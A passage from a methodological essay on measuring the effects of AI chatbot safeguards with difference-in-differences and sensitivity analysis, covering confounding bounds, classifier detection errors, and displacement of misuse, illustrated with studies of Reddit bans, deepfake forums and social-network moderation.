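Milli and colleagues used twelve covariates, including account age, number of tweets, and whether Twitter had restricted the account for breaking its rules. After weighting, almost all the standardized differences were below 0.1, which analysts usually accept as good balance. Despite this balance, the weighted analysis produced an estimate with the wrong sign. The covariates mostly described lifetime use, because users who never opted out had no opt-out date and therefore no "week before" to measure. A safeguard change with a known date avoids that difficulty.

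### Which case a safeguard resembles

The results differ largely because people received the treatment for different reasons, and the logs captured only some of those reasons. Whether someone saw a friend's link depended on tastes they shared with their friends, which are fairly stable and so show up well in six months of past sharing. Exposure to an advertisement depended on auctions whose details Facebook did not keep, and a month of past purchases could not make up for the missing details. On Twitter, users chose whether to receive the treatment, for reasons that the twelve covariates evidently did not capture.

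A strict mode that parents or schools can switch on resembles the Twitter case. A filter that a company applies to individual accounts, using risk scores it recalculates every hour, resembles the advertising case. Saving those scores would help the company's analysts considerably, because they could then compare filtered and unfiltered accounts that had the same score at the same time.

The filter on free accounts in the running example is somewhere in between. The company applied one rule to the whole tier, so there was no hour-by-hour selection, but users had chosen their own tier for reasons the logs only partly record. The logs may be nearly as useful as past sharing was on Facebook for common, long-established violations such as spam, but probably not for rare or new ones.

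### A test of difference-in-differences itself

All three studies compared people's behaviour after exposure without subtracting their earlier behaviour, so none of them tested difference-in-differences. Part of the bias that adjusting for past sharing removed on Facebook came from lasting differences in taste, which difference-in-differences removes without any covariates. The 91% therefore doesn't predict how much matching on past flags would improve a difference-in-differences estimate. Matching on past flags could also make the estimate worse, through regression to the mean.

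*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) includes a small direct test. It uses data from an American job-training experiment that Robert LaLonde made famous in 1986. The test compares the change in earnings of people whom the experiment had randomly denied training with that of 15,992 people from a national survey. Neither group received the training, so a perfect method would find an effect of zero.

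| Sample | Effect of training in the experiment | Difference-in-differences estimate (truth: 0) | Standard error | Error as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's original, 425 people | $886 | −$692 | $414 | −78% |
| Later subset, 260 people | $1,794 | $301 | $487 | 17% |
| Early participants, 142 people | $2,748 | −$326 | $592 | −12% |

Two of the three errors are modest, but the samples are too small to estimate the bias precisely. The 95% interval for the second runs from about −$650 to $1,260, so the true bias could be anywhere from −36% to 70% of the training's effect. The setting is also very different from a chatbot, because earnings are common and vary smoothly, whereas most accounts never commit a violation.

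### Bias as a product of four factors

Since logged covariates may leave a large bias, an analyst needs a way to judge how large it could be. In September 2026, Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, showed that the size of the bias from leaving out a confounder is exactly

bias = alignment × trend × selection × scale.

Selection measures how well the confounder predicts who was treated. Its square is the proportional increase in the treated units' average odds of treatment once the confounder is known. Trend measures how well the confounder predicts changes in the outcome, and its square is the share of the remaining variation in the control group's changes that the confounder explains. Alignment is the correlation in the control group between the confounder's effect on the odds of treatment and its effect on the outcome's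 change. Scale converts the product of the other three into the outcome's units, and the analyst can calculate it from the data.

Alignment and trend cannot exceed 1, but selection has no upper limit. An analyst can therefore set alignment and trend to 1, their worst case, and still get a finite bound if they can justify a limit on selection.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the formula with states that raised their minimum wage in 2007. They compare 584 counties in those states with 1,377 counties in states that had not. The estimated effect on teenage employment was −2.77% without covariates and −3.66% after adjusting for region, population, income, race, education and poverty. The covariates therefore moved the estimate by 0.0089, which the formula breaks down as follows:

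0.194 × 0.117 × 2.548 × 0.154 = 0.0089.

The third number shows that the two groups of counties were very different. Taking the covariates into account multiplied the treated counties' average odds of treatment by about 7.5 (1 + 2.548²). But the covariates explained only 1.4% of the variation in employment changes (0.117²), and their effects on treatment and on employment were weakly aligned, so the large imbalance made little difference to the estimate. These numbers describe covariates that Wang and colleagues observed. The numbers for a hidden confounder are unknown, so the analyst has to argue for a plausible range.

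The formula also applies to the invented platform if the analyst follows the same accounts over time. In the earlier end-of-term example, students accounted for 2 of the estimated reduction of 4 violations per 10,000 account-weeks. That would happen if students held 60% of free accounts and 20% of paid ones, and their violation rate fell by 5 per 10,000 account-weeks while other users' rate stayed the same.

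| Factor | Covariates in the minimum-wage study | Students on the invented platform |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.194 | 1 |
| Trend | 0.117 | 0.012 |
| Selection | 2.548 | 1 |
| Scale | 0.154 | 166 |
| Bias | 0.0089 | 2 |

The table shows absolute values. Selection is 1 because knowing who is a student doubles the free accounts' average odds of being free. Scale is the standard deviation of the change in a paid account's violation rate from one four-week period to the next, assuming violations occur at random. It is much larger than the effect because most accounts have no violations, while a single violation in four weeks amounts to 2,500 per 10,000 account-weeks.

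The trend factor is correspondingly tiny. Being a student explains only about 0.015% of the variation in accounts' changes, because nearly all of that variation is chance. It still produces half of the estimated effect, so dismissing a confounder of rare misuse because it explains so little variation would be a serious mistake.

### Robustness values

Wang and colleagues recommend that every study report two summary numbers, both of which assume perfect alignment. The robustness value is the smallest share of the remaining variation in both the treatment odds and the outcome's changes that a confounder would have to explain to overturn the result. The extreme robustness value is the smallest share it would have to explain in the treatment odds alone if it explained all the remaining variation in the outcome's changes.

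In the minimum-wage study, the robustness value is 4.38% and the extreme robustness value is 0.20%, at the 5% significance level. The robustness value corresponds to a confounder that raises the treated counties' average odds of treatment by 4.58%. If that confounder were a single yes-or-no trait unrelated to the covariates, its standardized difference between the groups would be about 0.2. Most of the observed covariates differed by more than 0.25, so Wang and colleagues do not consider such a confounder implausible.

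On the invented platform, the robustness value for the estimate of −4 is about 2.4%, ignoring sampling error. That value is hard to use because it assumes a confounder is related equally strongly to treatment and to changes in misuse, and for real confounders the two strengths will be very different. Being a student, for example, explains 50% of the variation in treatment odds and 0.015% of the variation in changes in misuse. An analyst of rare misuse should therefore state the two strengths separately.

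### Benchmarking against a logged covariate

Analysts often judge how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be by comparing it with a logged covariate, a method called benchmarking. They remove a strong covariate, such as account age, and repeat the analysis. They record how far the estimate moves and how much worse the remaining covariates are at predicting treatment and changes in the outcome. They then calculate the bias that an equally strong hidden confounder would cause and consider whether a stronger one could exist.

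Wang and colleagues did this for the effect of the minimum wage on employment. The table shows the upper 95% confidence limit for that effect, allowing for a hidden confounder as strong as each covariate. The conclusion that employment fell still holds wherever the limit is below zero.

| Hidden confounder as strong as | With that covariate's alignment | With alignment of 0.3 | With perfect alignment |
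|---|---|---|---|
| Region | −0.98% | +0.11% | +8.28% |
| Median income | −1.47% | −1.12% | +1.22% |
| Race | −1.61% | −1.06% | +2.53% |
| Poverty | −1.56% | −1.44% | −0.02% |

The result holds in every comparison in the first column but in only one in the last. Whether it holds therefore depends heavily on alignment, which is probably the hardest factor to judge from experience.

Benchmarking can mislead because a hidden confounder need not resemble the covariates that a company happened to log. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that it will, though they still find the exercise very useful. In the link-sharing experiment, adjusting for age, gender and general activity moved the estimate from 28.5 to 20.0, but the true value was 6.8. An analyst with only those covariates might cautiously allow for a hidden confounder as strong as all of them combined. That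 would move the estimate by another 8.5, to 11.5, which is still too high. The missing covariate, past sharing from the same website, moved the estimate by more than all the others together.

Correlated covariates cause a different problem. Removing account age may barely change the estimate if the analyst keeps the number of past requests, because older accounts have usually sent more. Account age then looks like a weak benchmark, but a hidden confounder could cause much more bias if no logged covariate stands in for it. Removing related covariates as a group gives a fairer benchmark.

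In the minimum-wage study, employment in the treated counties had already fallen by 3.8% relative to the others in 2006, before the increase, even after adjustment for covariates. Hidden confounders as strong and as closely aligned as the observed covariates could not have produced a gap that large. Either employers were reacting in advance, or a hidden confounder was stronger, or more closely aligned, than any observed covariate. An analyst who finds a similar gap before a safeguard change should not rely on benchmarks alone.

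### How this differs from Γ

Γ limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two accounts with the same covariates, while the selection factor is an average over all accounts. A limit on the first implies a limit on the second. If the odds for accounts with the same covariates differ by at most a factor of Γ, then

selection² ≤ (Γ − 1)² ÷ (4Γ),

because this is the largest variance, relative to the squared mean, that odds confined to such a range can have. At Γ = 2 the limit is 0.125.

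Wang and colleagues give a similar formula for a different restriction, in which learning the confounder can multiply or divide an account's odds by at most L. The limit is then (L − 1)² ÷ L, or 0.5 at L = 2. This limit is higher because one account's odds could double while another's halve, leaving them a factor of four apart.

The extreme robustness value for the minimum-wage result is 0.20%, which converts to a Γ of about 1.09 and is less negligible than it sounds. A confounder within that limit could not overturn the result, however closely it predicted employment. The result is still fragile, but no more so than those of the two studies that Keele and colleagues analyzed.

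The standard Γ calculation tests whether the safeguard had any effect on anyone, while Wang and colleagues' bounds apply to the average effect on the treated group. These bounds are in the outcome's own units, so a company could report that its filter prevented at least 1 violation per 10,000 account-weeks under stated assumptions. Wang and colleagues' method doesn't need matched pairs and can use machine learning to adjust for many covariates. But it needs data on each unit's change over time, whereas Keele and colleagues' quadruples work with different accounts in each period.

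Neither approach solves the problem of group-wide rollouts if the analyst treats accounts as independent. Wang and colleagues assume independent units in their calculations, and their example treats 1,961 counties as independent even though states set the minimum wage. With only one treated country, the selection factor has no limit, just as Λ had none for Countries A and B.

Bach and colleagues' method also multiplies a confounder's strength in predicting treatment by its strength in predicting changes. They tested it on simulated data with a true effect of 5 and a hidden confounder that pushed the average estimate to 5.3. With 500 observations, the ordinary one-sided 90% confidence interval contained the true effect 77% of the time. With 50,000 observations it never did, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong value. Intervals that allowed for the confounder's actual strength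 contained the true effect about 92% of the time at both sample sizes. The method therefore works when the analyst knows the confounder's strength, but analysts don't know it when they work with real data.

The two papers differ mainly in whose behaviour the analyst must make assumptions about. Bach and colleagues define the confounder's strength over treated and control units together. Wang and colleagues point out that the bias comes entirely from using the control group's change to predict what the treated group would have done, so only the confounder's strength within the control group matters. Under their approach, an analyst on the invented platform would have to judge how well being a student predicts changes in misuse among paid accounts, but not among free ones. Using the whole population can also make the worst-case bound wider than necessary.

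Bach and colleagues' version has an advantage for companies that release a filter to accounts in successive batches, because it covers treatments that start at different times. Wang and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

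## Errors the bound does not cover: changed detection and displaced misuse

The calculation of Γ takes the recorded outcome as given. The running example also assumes that the company detects misuse equally well before and after the new filter, and that filtering free accounts doesn't affect paid ones. If either assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the changepoint Γ is large.

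Randomization would not solve the problem of changed detection. Suppose a company randomly chooses which accounts get a filter, and the filter only makes misuse harder to detect. There is no hidden confounder, so Γ is exactly 1, yet recorded misuse falls further among the treated accounts. The analyst correctly rejects the sharp null hypothesis because the filter changed what the company recorded, even though it didn't change what users did.

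### When the safeguard changes what the company detects

Companies often count misuse with a classifier, which can make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless uses that it correctly leaves alone. The rate that the company observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Take an invented high-risk group of free accounts in which 2% of conversations break the rules, both before and after the new filter. Specificity is 99.9% throughout. The classifier catches 80% of violations at first, but users respond to the filter by rewording their requests, and it then catches only 60%:

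before: 0.80 × 2% + 0.1% × 98% = 1.70%

after: 0.60 × 2% + 0.1% × 98% = 1.30%.

Recorded misuse falls by about 24%, although users break the rules as often as before. Paid accounts keep the old filter and have no reason to reword anything, so their rate stays level. The difference-in-differences estimate therefore counts the whole fall as an effect of the new filter. In a large study with matched quadruples, the changepoint Γ would approach 1.15. If detection sensitivity fell to 20%, Γ would approach 1.86, which is higher than the 1.73 for a filter that actually prevents two thirds of misuse.

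Detection errors that occur at the same rate in every group and period bias the estimate much less. With a constant sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99.9%, difference-in-differences understates a real reduction by about a fifth but does not produce a false one. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, similarly reports that errors unrelated to the structure of the data only shrink an association, while patterned errors can change the conclusion. The models it tested tended to flag comments that addressed someone directly, even when no human rater found them toxic. A filter that changes how users phrase their requests could therefore make this kind of error more or less frequent.

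Small changes in specificity greatly affect the observed rate when misuse is rare. In the example above, a drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.5% would raise the observed rate by about 0.4 percentage points, as much as the 20-point fall in sensitivity lowered it. Misuse is even rarer in the running example, where free accounts commit only 12 violations in 200,000 requests. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 10 of those violations along with 200 harmless requests. A filter that halved misuse would then reduce flags by only about 2%.

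A safeguard can also change which requests are logged. Suppose free users send 100 forbidden requests a week, and the company logs only what the model receives. If a new filter stops 50 of those requests before they reach the model, recorded attempts fall from 100 to 50 even though users still make 100. To avoid this, the company can log every request before any filter acts on it and count attempts separately from requests the model fulfils. It should also group retries, because otherwise a user who rewords a refused request six times is counted as making seven attempts.

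Using the same classifier to block misuse and to count it is a worse mistake. If the company blocks everything the classifier flags, its count of completed misuse is zero, because the classifier missed all the remaining misuse.

A company may also update its classifier on the day it introduces a safeguard. If the update applies to both groups, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes its effect on the additive scale only if the groups start with the same misuse rate. Suppose sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% for everyone, while the true rate stays at 2% among free accounts and 1% among paid ones. The observed rate then falls by 0.4 percentage points among free accounts and 0.2 among paid ones, so the safeguard appears to have reduced misuse by 0.2 points. On a proportional scale, the falls are 24% and 22% and nearly cancel.

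### Making the counts comparable

The simplest remedy for changed detection is to run one fixed version of the classifier on stored conversations from both periods. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, used the same labelling model, instructions and number of runs for every batch. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared 25 chatbots across 777,453 conversations that a single moderation classifier had labelled, so different detectors could not explain the differences between chatbots. Rerunning a classifier requires the original text, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot relabel older conversations.

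In the invented case, the classifier never changed. Its sensitivity fell because users wrote differently, so freezing it would not help. To detect the drop, the analyst needs labels that do not depend on the classifier. People can label random samples of conversations from each group in each period, without knowing the group or period. The samples must include conversations the classifier did not flag, since these contain the violations it missed.

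At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 violations, too few to reliably distinguish 80% sensitivity from 60%. A sample of 5,000 contains about 100, which is enough, but four samples of that size require 20,000 labels.

Once the analyst has estimated sensitivity and specificity, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

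Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels made by language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the human labels that narrows it.

In the invented case, the corrected rate after the change is 1.198% ÷ 0.599 = 2%, which is right. If the analyst instead reuses the sensitivity measured before the filter, the result is 1.198% ÷ 0.799 = 1.5%, a false reduction of 25%. This is slightly larger than the false reduction with no correction.

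*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme example from real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and a third judged their answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. The judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model's answers, so one set of estimates could not fit both. Using separate estimates for each model removed the false confidence that the first was worse, but the 95% interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

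Fiedler got more useful results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (classifier's rate in all conversations − classifier's rate in the sample).

The method chooses λ, the weight given to the classifier's adjustment, to make the estimate as precise as possible. λ approaches zero when the classifier is poor, so a bad classifier does little harm. Suppose people find violations in 1.90% of 5,000 conversations sampled from May, and the classifier flags 1.25% of the sample but 1.30% of all May conversations. With λ = 0.92, the estimate is 1.90% + 0.92 × (1.30% − 1.25%) ≈ 1.95%. In the biology test, PPI++ identified the more accurate model but overestimated its lead, putting it at 14.9 points.

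Simple random samples become impractical when misuse is rare. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations for failures that the automated checks had missed. Even if a sample of that size contains no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, far above the misuse rate in the running example.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest deals with this problem. Its system estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. Pinterest uses scores from its enforcement models to sample risky content more often, then weights each item to cancel out its higher or lower chance of selection. The samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as they would if Pinterest ignored the scores.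 A separate language model labels the items, and people check a random subset. Pinterest also records which versions of the policy, instructions and model produced each label, and it periodically relabels old data to keep the figures comparable.

This approach would suit a chatbot whose users reword their requests. Reworded requests would get lower risk scores and so be selected less often, but the weights would compensate for this. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the scores much less accurate widened the confidence intervals by 63% but left the average error below 0.3%. The approach still depends on the labelling model recognizing reworded violations, so the human checks remain essential.

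Model-made labels can be poor even on ordinary chatbot logs. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a researcher labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. The model found 78% of the conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled that way were correct.

Human labels can also be biased. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that rare events systematically distort people's judgement, and it examines whether labellers' decisions shift with how often positive cases appear in their feedback. If they do, labelling March before May could create a difference between the months. Shuffling all four samples together and giving every labeller the same feedback should prevent this.

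### When misuse moves into the control group

Perfect detection doesn't help if the safeguard sends misuse into the control group. Displacement is misuse that moves to another account, product or company instead of stopping. Suppose a company filters one of its two products and, of the 40 incidents that disappear from it, 20 move to the other:

| Invented example: incidents per week | Before | After | Change |
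|---|---|---|---|
| Treated product | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Control product | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −60 |
| Both products together | 200 | 180 | −20 |

The estimate is three times the net reduction, because it counts each displaced incident twice: once when it leaves the treated product, and again when it arrives in the control. If the filter stops S incidents and moves M, then

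DiD = −(S + M) − M = −(S + 2M), while the net change is −S.

If a filter stopped no misuse but moved 20 incidents to the control product, the difference-in-differences estimate would be 40 incidents prevented. Displacement also raises the changepoint. If misuse is rare and both products have the same amount of use, the ceiling on Γ is 1.29 when the control product stays at 100 incidents and 1.41 when displacement raises it to 120.

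A distant control group, which displaced users can't easily reach, solves part of the problem. Suppose a similar product in another country stays at 100 incidents. The estimate is then −40, which is correct for the filter's effect on the treated product but still twice the net reduction. To get the net figure, the analyst can compare the nearby product with the distant one. Incidents on the nearby product rose by 20, so the net change is −40 + 20 = −20. Each comparison needs its own parallel trends assumption, and products in different countries are less likely to satisfy it.

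### Reddit's bans

In June 2020, Reddit banned around 2,000 of its forums, called subreddits, for toxicity and hate speech. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) followed 16,540 regular users of 15 popular banned subreddits for seven months before and after the ban. It measured what these users wrote elsewhere on Reddit and compared them with users of three large subreddits that Reddit did not ban.

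After the ban, 15.6% of the treated users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the control group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, according to a classifier that scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. But the scores of 5% of them rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the average score.

The users who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, with average scores of 0.167 and 0.147 before the ban. If an analyst compared everyone active before the ban with everyone active afterwards, toxicity would appear to fall by about 6%, and roughly a third of that fall would come from departures. Cima and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the remaining users with their own earlier behaviour. They presume that many of the users who left moved to other platforms, but their data cover only Reddit. Someone who returned under a new name would also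 appear to have left.

The study shows how hard it can be to find a control group that is both similar and unaffected. The subreddit r/donaldtrump, which might seem a natural comparison for the banned r/The_Donald, was almost inactive before the ban and surged afterwards, so Cima and colleagues used large general subreddits such as r/politics instead. Because the two groups had no users in common, they assume that the ban did not affect the control group. However, people from the banned subreddits could still have argued with control users in r/politics after the ban and changed how those users wrote.

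### Deepfake forums after a law and a closure

Displacement has a long history in sexual deepfakes. When Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018, many of its members moved to a site called MrDeepfakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its operators said a critical service provider had cut it off.

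*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, treats the vote and the closure as one event and examines three other sites. It compares each deepfake section with a synthetic control built from other pornographic sections of the same site. The table shows how far posts exceeded or fell short of the synthetic control after the event.

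| Section | Difference in posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.17 |

Posts did not fall significantly in any section, which is fairly good evidence that the event did not suppress sexual deepfakes on these sites. The evidence that it caused the increases is weaker. Posts on Website A began to diverge in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around the time of a British online-safety deadline. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so its traffic was still recovering when the House voted. On Website B, users choose their own tags, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some may have changed how they labelled their posts. So some images may have moved from "celebrities" to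 "AI-generated" without any change in what people uploaded.

The study interprets the results as displacement, but it did not track users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week over about seven years (48,734 in total). Unless its members had become much more active by 2025, they could not account for an extra 737 posts a week on Website A. Some of the growth may reflect better image generators, which would increase posts in AI sections but not in the other sections that form the synthetic control.

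The design also assumes that the event did not affect those other sections. If former MrDeepfakes users also posted ordinary pornography there, the synthetic control would rise and the study would understate the increase in deepfakes.

### A restriction with little sign of displacement

McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, reports a contrary case. On 27 July 2022, Google tightened its moderation requirements for apps in its Play Store. The change put pressure on two social networks popular with American conservatives: Gettr, which was already in the store, and Truth Social, which wanted to join. McRae used Gab, a similar network excluded from the store since 2017, as the control, and scored 28 million posts by 62,000 users with a single version of a threat classifier.

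The triple-difference design compares users who had posted more threats with users who had posted fewer, before and after the policy, on the affected networks and on Gab. For each standard deviation increase in how threatening a user's earlier posts were, threat scores fell by an extra 44% of the earlier average on Gettr and 26% on Truth Social, relative to Gab.

To look for displacement, McRae identified 2,555 people with the same username on Gettr and Gab. After the policy, their posts on Gab changed no differently from those of other Gab users. People who left Gettr after the policy briefly posted more threats on Gab just before leaving, then returned to their usual level. McRae suggests that the policy caused little migration because it drew little attention. Google did not remove the networks, and McRae found no press coverage of the change.

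This is useful evidence against assuming that misuse always moves elsewhere, but McRae could not see every possible destination, and people who want to avoid moderation may choose a new username. The data also contain only posts that survived moderation, so they show that readers saw fewer threats, but not how much of the fall came from users writing fewer and how much from moderators deleting them.

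Regression to the mean may explain part of the fall. McRae ranked users by their own earlier posts, and the sample contains about 34 earlier posts per user on Gettr, 198 on Truth Social and 578 on Gab. The Gettr averages were therefore probably the noisiest and the most likely to fall sharply, and the estimated effect is also largest on Gettr, followed by Truth Social and then Gab. But regression to the mean cannot easily explain the whole fall, because the most threatening users' scores kept falling for several weeks after the policy instead of dropping all at once.

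A chatbot filter probably lies somewhere between Google's policy and Reddit's bans. A company can introduce it without announcing it, but users notice when the chatbot refuses their requests, and they can easily find another.

### Measuring misuse across services

A company can also link accounts that belong to the same person, for example by phone number or payment card, to count treated users' misuse across all its products. X and xAI could have done this when X's restrictions left the standalone Grok app available.

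Tracking people who move to other companies' services is harder. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, did it with a browser extension, installed by volunteers, that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube and recorded how people used these and other sites. Time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and people partly replaced the treated sites with others. Facebook could have seen the fall in its own logs, but not where people went. The method would work less well for misuse, since few people who make illegal images would volunteer to have their browsing recorded.

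Evaluators can instead count the harmful output itself, such as sexualized images of real people on public sites, whichever tool made it. The total falls only if fewer images appear, so users switching tools does not look like success. But the count misses private images, and a single company's effect may be too small to detect. If its chatbot makes 5% of the images and a filter prevents half of those without displacement, the total falls by 2.5%, which ordinary weekly variation could easily hide.

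Ding and colleagues identify 11 types of technology that support such images, including image generators, app stores, search engines and payment processors, and they urge researchers to study how restricting one affects the others. For a single filter, an analyst could start with the services that blocked users are most likely to try next. If misuse rises on those services soon after the filter starts, but not on services they are less likely to try, displacement is a plausible explanation.
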